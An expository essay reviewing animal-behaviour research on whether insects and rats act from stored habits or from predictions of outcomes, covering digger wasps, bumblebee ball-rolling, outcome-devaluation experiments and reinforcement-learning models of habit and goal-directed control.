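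Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted the passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine. He suggested that consciousness is simply the highest degree of the opposite of sphexishness, a remark quoted in the online essay *Variagenics; or, What is ability-to-act-in-light-of-norms for?* He thought that people have a kind of "loop detector" that fires when they start repeating themselves. Dennett had used the wasp since 1973, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he described a common fear about free will as the fear that we are sphexish too, only less obviously. In *Freedom Evolves*, where he popularised choice machines, he again used the word, this time to describe insects in general.

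### The wasps that broke the cycle

The forty repetitions come from Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist who reported the experiment in 1879. As Keijzer points out, Fabre also reported the opposite result. All the wasps he tried in one colony kept inspecting, but at a second colony, a wasp of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. A third group behaved like the first. Fabre treated the quicker wasps as exceptions, without explaining why. He rejected evolution and believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, so the wasps that kept inspecting suited his view of instinct.

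The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, Darwinists who saw variation everywhere in wasp behaviour, repeated the test, and their wasp soon stopped inspecting. *The Science of Life*, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells (1931), told both stories in one paragraph. Wooldridge listed that book among his references but retold only the forty repetitions, without naming Fabre, so his readers in computing and philosophy had little chance of finding the rest.

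Meanwhile, ethologists, who study animal behaviour mainly in natural conditions, kept testing the wasps. Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner, the Ribis and Jane Brockmann all report wasps that stopped repeating the inspection, though some took much longer than others.

| Experimenter | Species | Result of repeatedly moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | one wasp inspected 40 times, until Fabre gave up |
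| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | wasps dragged the prey straight in after a few trials |
| Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | one wasp dragged the prey in after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 repetitions before the wasp broke off |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | no more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis* | one wasp repeated 15 times, then seized the prey before he could move it |
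| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "several" repetitions, then straight in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | of 31 wasps, 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke the cycle, 5 stopped searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She placed the prey at 15 different spots in random order, up to 8 centimetres from the burrow, and then returned it to where the wasp had left it. The wasps always drew it in from there. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. More than a third of her wasps went through all 15 rounds, so the repetition was not peculiar to Fabre's first colony, but her results do not support the claim that every wasp repeats forever.

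The repeated visits may also be useful. Teschner found that some wasps turn around inside the burrow, so they must enter it before they can grip the prey and pull it in backwards. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering kept the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. Parasites are also a regular danger to the nest. Even a prediction-value system might therefore repeat the inspection. Suppose a visit takes one minute and a parasite in the burrow would waste 500 minutes of work. Another visit is worthwhile if the chance that a parasite has entered since the last visit exceeds 1 in 500, and a cricket that keeps moving is little evidence that the entrance is safe.

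A wasp could also break the cycle without predicting anything. Her tendency to inspect may weaken each time she does it, as many responses do with repetition. Or she may have another rule for when the usual one fails. *Variagenics* mentions a rule of this kind in earwigs. The mother tends her eggs by turning and licking them, but she eats them if something disturbs the nest. A rule such as "after several inspections, drag the prey straight in" would let a wasp pass the cricket test without any idea of what the inspection is for.

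The digger wasp story can still illustrate how a stored policy falls into a loop, and it is good evidence that some wasps repeat a routine many times when an observer can see a shortcut. It doesn't show that insects in general are rigid. It is also a poor test of prediction, because situation-action and prediction-value systems can each either repeat the visit or stop.

Other observations of the same wasps make them look more capable. Baerends and his wife found that *Ammophila adriaansei* provisions several nests over the same few days and inspects each before deciding how much to bring. By changing the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, they showed that one inspection determined how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day and the next. The situation in a situation-action system can therefore include something the animal saw the day before. Teschner watched a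 wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times as she turned around to grip it. The seventh time, she grabbed it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. One success after six failures doesn't show whether she foresaw that the caterpillar would slide or varied her movements until one of them worked.

### What an internal simulation would add

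Barbara Webb, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, has a more useful criterion than flexibility. In her lecture slides *Do bees have Bayesian brains?*, she describes her field as roughly knowing enough about insects to build similarly competent robots, which requires knowing which mechanism produces a behaviour. Webb doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line around cognition, but she thinks a mechanism that internally simulates something in the outside world fits the traditional idea of it well. The maggot's steering rule contains no such simulation, because the maggot responds to the light without modelling the result.

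Some insects do better by this standard. *The internal maps of insects* explains that many species keep a running estimate of the distance and direction to their nest, an ability called path integration. An ant that walks 3 metres north and then 4 metres east from its nest has a home vector of 5 metres pointing back to the nest. The estimate changes as the ant moves, so it tracks a fact about the world that the ant can't see from where it is. Insects can also store vectors for feeding places.

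This satisfies Webb's criterion but not the definition of a prediction-value system. The vector gives the ant's position relative to the nest, and a rule such as "when carrying food, follow the vector home" can then guide it back. Recent models of insect navigation reproduce a wide range of behaviour with path integration and remembered views, without significant knowledge of how places connect. An ant would need more than this to compare two routes by where each would lead.

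A *forward model*, which takes the current state and a movement command and predicts what will happen next, comes closer to a prediction-value system. For example, when a fly turns left, the scene sweeps to the right across its eyes, and a forward model would let it discount this motion and notice anything else that moves. There is evidence that several kinds of insect make such predictions. These are a simple form of P(o | s, a), but the fly may compute them only for the movement it is already making. To choose by prediction, it would have to run the model for movements it has not yet started, attach values to the predicted outcomes and compare them.

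The word "expectation" can refer to a simple or an elaborate mechanism. *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions* describes fruit flies whose response to a surface depends on the surfaces they visited over the previous minutes. The flies might build an explicit model of their surroundings that lists the surfaces, when they visited each one and how long they stayed. The paper suggests that, perhaps more realistically, they convert their experiences into something simpler.

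A fly could decide when to lay an egg by a simple rule. It could keep a running average of the quality of recent surfaces and lay whenever the present surface is at least as good as that average. After walking over surfaces of quality 8, the fly would reject one of quality 5, but it would accept that surface if it had met only surfaces of quality 2. This rule doesn't require the fly to compare the results of laying now and waiting. An experimenter could test for this comparison by showing the fly that it can no longer reach the better surfaces. A fly that predicts the result of waiting should accept quality 5 at once, whereas a fly using the average would accept it only after the average had fallen.

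### Fly larvae and the prospect of sugar

Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel, in *Outcome expectations drive learned behaviour in larval Drosophila* (2006), looked for expectations in an even simpler animal, the fruit-fly larva. They trained larvae on dishes where one odour accompanied sugar and another did not, then let them choose between the two odours. On a plain dish, the larvae moved toward the odour that had accompanied sugar. On a dish that already contained sugar, they showed no such preference. Their training had been the same, so they had evidently not forgotten the odour. Gerber and Hendel concluded that a larva compares its present situation with the remembered reward and follows the odour only when it would gain by doing so.

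A simpler explanation is that a larva could compare two numbers, much as a thermostat compares its set point with the temperature. The larva would approach the odour if m, the value it has stored for the odour, is greater than c, the value of what it is tasting now. If training has set m at 5, the larva approaches the odour on a plain dish, where c is 0, and ignores it on a sugared dish, where c is 5. Because m is a cached value, the larva does not need to remember that the reward was sugar or imagine arriving at the odour.

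The experiments with bad tastes fit this picture better than that of a larva that looks ahead. After learning that an odour went with an unpleasant taste, the larvae avoided the odour on dishes that tasted bad but not on plain dishes. Yet a larva that predicted "this way leads to something worth −5" would have good reason to avoid that way from a dish worth 0. A switch explains the result more easily, if a bad taste turns on escape behaviour and the memory then steers it. A larva that looks ahead might still fail to avoid the odour on a plain dish if it took the plain taste as a sign that the odour no longer meant what it used to, but this is an extra assumption.

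To rule out the cached number, an experimenter would have to make sugar bad for the larvae without the odour present, then test them on a plain dish. If m is still 5, the larvae will crawl toward the odour as before. If they remember sugar as the outcome and now value it less, they should not do so.

### Heat against sugar

Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), gave bees a choice between feeders marked by different colours. Some feeders were heated to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful, and held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The others were unheated and held solutions of 10 to 40 per cent. When both kinds were equally sweet, the bees avoided the hot feeders. The weaker the solution in the unheated feeders, the more often the bees fed from the hot ones. They used the colours to decide, so the trade-off took place in the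 brain and was not just a change in how strongly the heat receptors responded.

This is strong evidence against a fixed reflex of the form "if hot, withdraw". It also shows that bees can put two different considerations on one scale, which a prediction-value system has to do to compute V. But cached values are also on one scale. Suppose the sugar at the hot colour has been worth 40 and the heat subtracts 25, so the bee's stored value for that colour has settled at 15. She then prefers an unheated feeder worth 20 and rejects one worth 10. Her choices reflect both heat and sugar, although she stores only one number for each colour. Some variation from visit to visit would turn this sharp switch into the gradual one that Gibbons and colleagues found.

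The two accounts predict different behaviour if only one component changes after the bee has learned the colours. She could, for example, taste the 40 per cent solution somewhere else, with something bitter added. A bee that remembers what the hot feeder contains should stop tolerating the heat on her next visit, whereas a bee with a stored value of 15 would first have to return and find the reward worse than predicted. Gibbons and colleagues' original experiment also bears on whether insects feel pain, which is a separate question from how they select actions.

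### Devalued rewards

Biologists have run tests of this kind on insects, usually by changing the value of a reward after the animal has learned which odour goes with it. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which crickets learned to associate an odour with water, then drank their fill. Crickets that had received standard training no longer responded to the odour, but those that had received extended training still did.

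Mizunami uses the results to decide between two theories. One is that the odour calls up an internal representation of the water, and the cricket responds according to the water's current value. The other is that the odour triggers the response directly. The crickets seem to start out responding in the first way and shift to the second with practice, much as the commuter's route became a habit.

*Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets*, which uses the same procedure, reports earlier controls that tested whether being full of water makes crickets sluggish or changes how they smell things. Drinking to satiation did not change untrained crickets' innate odour preferences or reduce the senses, movements or motivation needed to respond to a learned odour.

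An explanation based on thirst is harder to rule out. Minsky's rule for eating included hunger in its condition, and a cricket may likewise have learned "if thirsty and this odour, approach". This rule would no longer apply once the cricket had drunk, so the cricket could stop approaching without representing water. The effect of extended training counts somewhat against this explanation, because more practice should strengthen the whole rule, including its condition, and it is unclear why thirst would stop mattering. But this evidence is indirect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) also warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*, based on research on people, that insufficient devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. A highly trained cricket might still have acted on the value of water if the procedure had reduced that value further.

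A better test would be to train crickets that are both hungry and thirsty to associate one odour with water and another with sugar, then give them only water. If both rules have the same condition, "hungry and thirsty", the response to both odours should weaken equally. If the crickets remember which odour goes with which reward, only the response to the water odour should drop.

Fruit flies show some of this specificity. *Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories* reports that flies that had learned to associate odours with sucrose responded less to all of those odours after receiving sucrose again. Other foods do not produce this drop, and neither do sugars without calories, so neither a general loss of appetite nor sweetness alone can be the cause. A pure cached value would not allow this, so the memory must retain some link to sucrose in particular. The spread of the change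 across odours also fits an outcome model with separate values, in which news that a fruit is poisonous changes one number and every choice that depends on it.

The flies may nevertheless update the value of each odour before they choose. The authors compare their results with research on reconsolidation, in which a memory becomes open to change after something reactivates it. Sucrose without an odour might reactivate every memory linked to sucrose and immediately weaken each one. When the fly later meets one of the odours, it would use a stored value that is already lower, without recalling sucrose. To find out whether the value is updated earlier or computed at the moment of choice, an experimenter could lower the value of sucrose and then restore it just before the test, without presenting the odours again. A value computed at the moment of choice should recover with the value of sucrose,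 while weakened memories should stay weak unless the restoration also changes them.

Experimenters can also make the reward itself unpleasant, which avoids the problem of thirst but adds the problem of illness. *Toxic but Drank* describes a honeybee experiment designed to control for illness. After the bees had learned to associate an odour with sugar, one group received sugar on their antennae and then an aversive liquid to drink, four times. A second group received the same sugar and liquid at separate times. Any illness from drinking should affect both groups, but only the first could learn that the sugar leads to something bad. If only the first group then responds less to the odour, illness alone can't explain it.

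All of these tests are limited because the experimenter delivers the odour and the reward whatever the animal does. The animal can therefore learn that the odour predicts sugar without learning that any of its own actions produces sugar. In the notation used earlier, it may know P(o | s) but not P(o | s, a).

### Bumblebees and balls

Experiments in which bees move objects test actions more directly. Olli Loukola and colleagues, in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), taught bumblebees that a small ball had to be at a certain spot for a sugar reward to appear. The bees then had to move a displaced ball to that spot. Those that watched a live bee or a model bee do this learned the task more efficiently than bees that saw a hidden magnet move the ball or saw no demonstration. The demonstrators moved a ball a long distance, but observers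 with a choice of several balls tended to use the one closest to the target, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved.

The observers had therefore learned more than a sequence of movements. They may have predicted that any ball at the target would bring sugar and that the nearest would be quickest to move. Alternatively, since they had already learned that a ball at the target meant sugar, the demonstration may have drawn their attention to balls and to pushing them. If a bee then goes to the target and pushes the first ball she meets towards it, she will usually pick the nearest without comparing distances. Blocking the nearest ball's path with an obstacle that is visible from the start would distinguish between these explanations. A bee that predicts the result of pushing should go to another ball without trying the blocked one.

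In June 2026, Loukola's group published a harder test in *Science*, in which bumblebees had to move a ball underneath an artificial flower on the ceiling and climb onto the ball to drink. According to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, the chamber was too low for the bees to hover and drink, and 16 of the 22 bees tested got the ball into the correct pit out of several. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* compares this to Wolfgang Köhler's experiments of a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana.

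Whether the bees predicted anything depends on what they knew beforehand. They had learned that the blue flower held sugar and that the ball could move. Perry and colleagues (2017) describe advanced cognition as combining information from separate events to produce something new and useful, which the ball task seems to require. The university quotes lead author Akshaye Bhambore as saying that nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball. But according to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (Bhambore and colleagues, 2026), bees in some groups could have had earlier experience of moving a ball to reach a reward.

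That experience could have left them with a rule to push balls when sugar is near, but not with the whole solution. KEYT, an American news outlet, reports that Loukola contrasted the ceiling task with a simpler one, pushing the ball off the flower, which he said the bees could learn without understanding anything. Pushing a ball off a flower moves it away from the sugar, but the ceiling task requires moving it closer, so a bee that only repeated the trained movement would tend to push the ball the wrong way.

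She might still succeed by pushing the ball about until it happened to be under the flower, or by steering it toward the blue she could see. Each bee had only one test of up to 15 minutes, so she couldn't improve from one test to the next, but she could try many things within it. Bhambore and colleagues added three controls against these possibilities:

- A barrier hid the flower from the place where the ball started.
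- In a longer version, the bee had to move the ball past several barriers, and a comparison group did the same task with no flower at all.
- In the last experiment, the bee could see the flower's location while she got used to the arena. At the test, she had to move the ball into one of two compartments, with the flower out of sight from the starting position.

Bees still succeeded in these conditions, and the researchers concluded that the actions were goal-directed. The results make it unlikely that the bees only pushed the ball toward a visible target. But a bee could still pass the last test by remembering where the flower was and pushing the ball ahead of her as she went there, because she had learned to push balls. She would need the kind of spatial memory that path integration already requires, but she would not need to predict what a ball under the flower would let her do. The researchers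 recorded which compartment each bee had inspected last before moving the ball, which can help show whether she was just returning to a place she had recently visited.

Bees that moved the ball only when it would help would be stronger evidence of prediction. If the flower were back on the floor, a bee that predicts results should leave the ball alone and drink, while one that takes a ball wherever she remembers sugar should bring it along. Bhambore told Scientific American that the next step is to see whether bees can tell an object that works from one that doesn't. He also mentioned a few bees that ignored the ball and hung from the ceiling to try to drink. Those bees counted as failures in the experiment, but they suggest something like Bennett's unity condition, since bees used different movements to reach the same sugar. To meet the condition, a single bee would have to switch between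 the two methods depending on which would work.

The test Mizunami describes for odours would also be useful here. After a bee has learned to move a ball for sugar, an experimenter could make that sugar worthless to her in another place and see whether she leaves the next ball alone. Insects can also learn actions in the laboratory with much less equipment, and the same test would work there. In *Shaping of olfactory responses by taste in a new assay*, fruit flies learned to give themselves more and more of an attractive odour over a session. The increase shows that they learned from the consequences of their actions, but cached action values would also produce it. An experimenter would therefore need to measure what the flies do at their first opportunity after the odour has lost its value.

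## Rats pressing levers

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat soon presses again. On a view that goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, the food has strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the sight of the lever now triggers the press. On Edward Tolman's view, the rat has learned that pressing brings food. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that on Tolman's view, but not on Thorndike's, the rat should press less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing no longer produces it. These two changes correspond to those in the example of the fruit and the cliff, where the fruit became poisonous and the controls were crossed.

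Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it adjusts to the current value of its outcome and to what currently causes that outcome, and *habitual* if it does not. Rats are capable of both kinds of action.

### The outcome devaluation test

Outcome devaluation tests the first prediction in three steps. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they let the rat eat that food and inject the rat with lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike the food. Finally, they return the lever and count the rat's presses without delivering any food. Instead of making the rat ill, some researchers feed it a large meal of the same food just before the test.

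Training alone can't show which of the two kinds of control a rat is using, because a rat with a stored rule and a rat that expects a pellet will both press the lever. As with the news about the poisoned fruit, the illness has to occur away from the lever, so that the rat can't just learn that pressing has a bad result.

The final test has to leave out the food for the same reason. Even a rat that pressed out of habit would press less after getting a pellet that now disgusted it. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats put off their food by lithium kept pressing as much as other rats while no food came. When pressing produced the food again, those that had received only saline before the test pressed less. If these rats had been tested only with food, their habit would have looked like goal-directed action.

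Any rat eventually stops pressing a lever that brings no food, so a test without food needs a control group. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) let hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them another food for free. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group when tested without food.

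Both groups had received the same treatment, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. In the second experiment, the rats had been given both foods in the same sessions, so they couldn't have associated the earned food more closely with the place. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A rule such as "if hungry, press" would have produced the same amount of pressing in both groups, and so would a cached value, since the rats had not pressed the lever between the training and the test. The rats must have remembered which food pressing brought and used that food's new value. The insect experiments have not yet provided this evidence.

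### Practice and habit

In 1982, Adams reported that extensive training removed the effect. His rats had received food for every press, and after enough practice they kept pressing when the food had lost its value. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan reviewed such experiments in their 2005 paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They describe pressing as sensitive to devaluation after moderate training and insensitive after extensive training.

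*Accelerated habit formation* rules out the possibility that its rats kept pressing simply because they still liked the food. The rats that went on pressing as before visited the food tray less often than rats without the aversion.

Practice doesn't always have this effect. Daw and colleagues note that rats remain sensitive after extensive training if they learn two actions for two different foods. In 2019, Garr and Delamater trained rats for 60 days on a sequence of two actions, rewarding every completed sequence, and the rats were still goal-directed. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk some, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Individual rats changed in different directions between the two tests. This is weaker evidence than a taste aversion would be, because drinking alcohol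 may slow a rat down, though the researchers also tried a more dilute solution.

Habits can also appear much sooner. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever slid into the chamber. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but no longer were by the sixth. The lever's sudden appearance is a clear signal to press, which gives a stored rule the situation it needs to match.

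*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* even reports pressing that was insensitive to devaluation at the start of learning, the reverse of the usual order. The total number of presses is therefore a poor guide to which kind of control a rat will use. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that researchers have also had trouble producing habits in people through practice.

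One proposed explanation is that rats stay goal-directed as long as they notice that pressing more brings more food. Suppose each press has a 1 in 20 chance of delivering a pellet. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets about one pellet a minute, and if it doubles its pace, it gets about two. Psychologists call this a ratio schedule. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, so pressing 40 times a minute instead of 20 brings hardly any more food. If this explanation is right, habits should form more easily on interval schedules.

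The rats that pressed for alcohol fit this explanation, because on average one press in three was rewarded. Adams's rats are harder to explain this way, because every press had been rewarded. A well-practised rat may press so steadily that it no longer experiences what a change of pace would do, but the alcohol rats also had plenty of practice. Few researchers have varied the amount of training on ratio schedules, so the explanation remains unsettled.

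### Damage to the striatum

If habits and goal-directed actions come from different processes, damage to the right part of the brain might remove one and leave the other. Researchers found such parts in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) studied rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, its upper outer part. Daw and colleagues report that these rats learned to press the lever fairly normally, but still pressed less when the food lost its value, even after the extended training that produces habits in intact rats.

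Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle of the brain, has the opposite effect. In a 2005 experiment by Yin and colleagues, rats with this damage kept pressing for devalued food after only moderate training, when intact rats would have pressed less. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes a strong consensus that habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum and goal-directed control depends on the dorsomedial striatum.

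The two results are more convincing together than either would be alone. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum preserves goal-directed control in rats that would otherwise have lost it. If brain damage merely made rats worse at learning, or if goal-directed control were just the harder of two tasks, damage anywhere might remove that control, but it would not preserve it.

Faure and colleagues (2005) found both kinds of control in the same animals. They gave rats long training on two tasks, a lever press and a chain pull, each with its own signal and its own food. When an action's food was devalued, intact rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain less. Rats that had lost much of the dopamine supply to the striatum reduced both actions. We can therefore classify a particular action at a particular time as situation-action or prediction-value, but not a whole rat.

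Damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the rat's brain, makes even moderately trained pressing insensitive to devaluation. When Coutureau and Killcross (2003) temporarily inactivated a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, in rats that had already formed a habit, the rats' pressing became goal-directed again. The rats had evidently kept their knowledge of what pressing brings, even though it had not been affecting their behaviour.

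Later experiments complicate this division of labour. *Selective lesions of the dorsomedial striatum impair serial spatial reversal learning* describes rats that had to switch levers each time the researchers changed which one produced food. Dorsomedial damage made the rats inflexible, especially in the early reversals, while dorsolateral damage did not. This resembles the test with crossed controls, but the rats received food for correct presses, so they could also have solved the task by relearning cached values. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that inflammation in the dorsomedial striatum strengthened goal-directed control, whereas destroying the area removes it. Astrocytes are cells that support neurons, and disrupting them evidently changes how the area works without disabling it.

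### A planner and a store of values

Daw and colleagues proposed a reason for a brain to have both kinds of control. In their model, a planner and a store of cached action values learn the same task. For each action, the brain uses the estimate from whichever is less uncertain.

The planner learns what each action leads to. It works out the value of pressing by following the chain from the press to the pellet in the tray, then from the visit to the tray to eating the pellet. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, calls this a *model-based* method. The store works without such a chain, so it is *model-free*. This makes it quick to use but slow to learn. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give a standard rule for updating such a number:

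Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the cached value of action a in situation s, and R is the immediate reward. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest cached value among the actions available in the next situation, s′. The learning rate η sets how much Q(s, a) changes with each update, and γ discounts later rewards.

To see why this is slow, suppose both values start at 0, η is 0.5, the food is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). When the rat presses on the first trial, the value of pressing stays at 0 because the tray visit that follows still has a value of 0. The rat then visits the tray and eats, which raises the value of the visit to 0.5. On the second trial, the value of pressing rises to 0.25 and that of the visit to 0.75. On the third, the value of pressing reaches 0.5. The planner can value pressing correctly as soon as it has learned both links,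 which may take only one trial.

Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the planner's calculation adds some noise, which doesn't disappear with practice. The store avoids this noise because it only looks up a number. So although the planner is more accurate while experience is scarce, the store can become more accurate later.

They measure uncertainty as variance, the average squared error to expect in an estimate. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that after n rewarded trials, the variance for the value of pressing is:

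- Planner: 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.1/n
- Store: 0.02 + 0.4/n

The terms with n shrink as the rat gains experience, and the store's term is larger because the store learns more slowly. Some uncertainty always remains because the task might change, and the store has more because it would adjust more slowly. The planner's 0.02 is the noise from two steps of calculation, at 0.01 each. A visit to the tray is only one step from the food, so the planner's noise for it is 0.01. For simplicity, the store's uncertainty is the same for both actions.

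| Action and training | Planner's variance | Store's variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing, after 10 rewards | 0.035 | 0.060 | planner |
| Pressing, after 100 rewards | 0.026 | 0.024 | store |
| Visiting the tray, after 100 rewards | 0.016 | 0.024 | planner |
| Pressing, 100 rewards split between two actions | 0.027 | 0.028 | planner |

Control of pressing passes to the store after 60 rewards. Suppose the planner and the store both assign pressing a value of 0.8, and the food then becomes worthless. The planner's value drops to 0, while the store's stays at 0.8. In the model, the probability of an action with value Q is proportional to e^(βQ), so better actions are more likely but not certain. If β = 3 and the only alternative is visiting the empty tray, which has a value of 0, a rat under the store's control still presses 92 per cent of the time, compared with half the time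 under the planner's control.

The table also reproduces the exceptions. Visits to the tray remain sensitive to devaluation because they need less calculation. When rats are trained on two actions, both remain sensitive because the rats get less experience of each. In this simple version, more training would eventually give the store control of both actions. In the full model, old experience gradually loses its relevance, so the planner can stay in control indefinitely.

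Daw and colleagues set out to explain the pattern of results, not to match exact response rates. Their explanation depends heavily on the noise they assumed. Without the 0.02 of noise added for the planner, its variance in the example would always be lower than the store's, and no habit would ever form. The report that learning began with insensitivity is a more direct problem, because the planner was more certain early in training in all of their simulations. Still, the model makes habits look sensible, since both controllers pursue the same rewards and the brain uses whichever is likely to be more accurate.

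A rat could also pass the devaluation test without planning through each step. Carvalho and colleagues describe a third method, the *successor representation*, which stores how often each future state is likely to follow the present one, with later visits counting for less, and keeps the values of those states separate. A rat could store a prediction that pressing usually leads to a pellet and multiply it by the pellet's current value. If the pellet becomes disgusting, the value of pressing drops at once. But if the steps between the press and the pellet change, the stored prediction stays out of date until the rat relearns it.

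Such a rat would still be a prediction-value system by the definition used here, with a compiled outcome model. Devaluation therefore provides good evidence that rats connect an action with a particular outcome and its value, but much weaker evidence that they search through a sequence of events before acting.

### Tasting before choosing

Making a rat dislike a food doesn't always change its pressing, even early in training. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar water in a single session and then received one injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. When tested without sugar water, the rats kept pressing unless they had tasted it again since the injection. It seems that the illness made the taste unpleasant, but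 the rats had to experience this before they pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*.

Changes in need can have the same effect. In a 1995 experiment, Balleine and colleagues taught hungry rats to perform two actions in sequence for food pellets, then let them eat their fill of ordinary food. The rats performed the second action less, but they performed the first less only if they had been able to eat the pellets while full. A rat may therefore predict the pellet correctly and still overvalue it, because it last ate one when it was hungry.

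Robert Rescorla found a different result with rats that pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After he paired one of the rewards with illness once, the rats performed the action that earned that reward less, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how close the action is to the reward. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the food, and they pushed the panel less without tasting the food again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever was closer to the reward.

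To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. After one session with sugar water as the reward, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to link the illness with the sugar. During that session the two groups had performed the actions at similar rates, 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute for the first action and 6.9 and 6.5 for the second. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the groups did not differ on the first. When the sugar water returned, the rats that had learned to dislike it soon performed both actions less.

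In a second experiment, all the rats received the immediate injection. Half then tasted the sugar water again, while the others drank plain water. The extra taste reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that cues associated with the reward directly affect actions close to it, while more distant actions depend on a value the rat has learned by tasting.

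If they are right, a drop in an action close to the food is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems, since a cue could cause the drop without the rat considering what the action would bring. Their account also offers a different explanation for why visits to the tray stay sensitive after long practice, which Daw and colleagues attribute to the planner.

Daw and colleagues also explain the need for another taste differently. They suggest that the planner may already have the right value, but with too much uncertainty to take control. Tasting the food reduces that uncertainty, so the planner takes over from the store. If this is right and tasting only settles which controller acts, rats whose store is disabled, for example by dorsolateral damage, shouldn't need the taste, whereas they still should if tasting is how the planner learns the value.

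### The salt lever

A rat's response to a cue can change, and even reverse, before the rat again tastes what the cue predicts. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with levers that slid into the chamber. One lever, accompanied by a sound, signaled that a tube would deliver a very salty solution into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, signaled sugar water, and a third signaled neither. The rats didn't have to do anything to receive either solution. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

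After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that created a strong need for salt, a state new to them. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, although that concentration of salt had always disgusted them. They paid no more attention than before to the sugar lever or the lever that signaled nothing. Several days later, with their salt balance restored, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, again before they had retasted the solution at that strength.

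A cached value can't explain the first approach. Everything the rats had learned about the lever was bad, so its stored value should have been negative. Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a formula that adds log κ to the learned value, where κ represents the body's current state. When the body is in its normal state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −3 keeps that value. If the need for salt raises log κ to 5, the lever's value becomes −3 + 5 = 2, and the rat approaches it.

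But adding 5 to every lever's value would also have made the third lever attractive, and the rats ignored it. The adjustment must apply only to cues for salt, so the rats must have remembered which lever meant a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge likewise think that the brain combines a sensory memory of saltiness with the present need, and so gives the cue a value that the rat has never experienced.

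Earlier experiments support this. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had drunk salt mixed with a sour or bitter flavour. When they later needed salt for the first time, they sought out and drank the flavour without salt, even though they had never tasted salt while needing it. Evolution could have given rats an inborn tendency to value salt according to how much they need it, but they had to learn the link from the lever or the flavour to salt.

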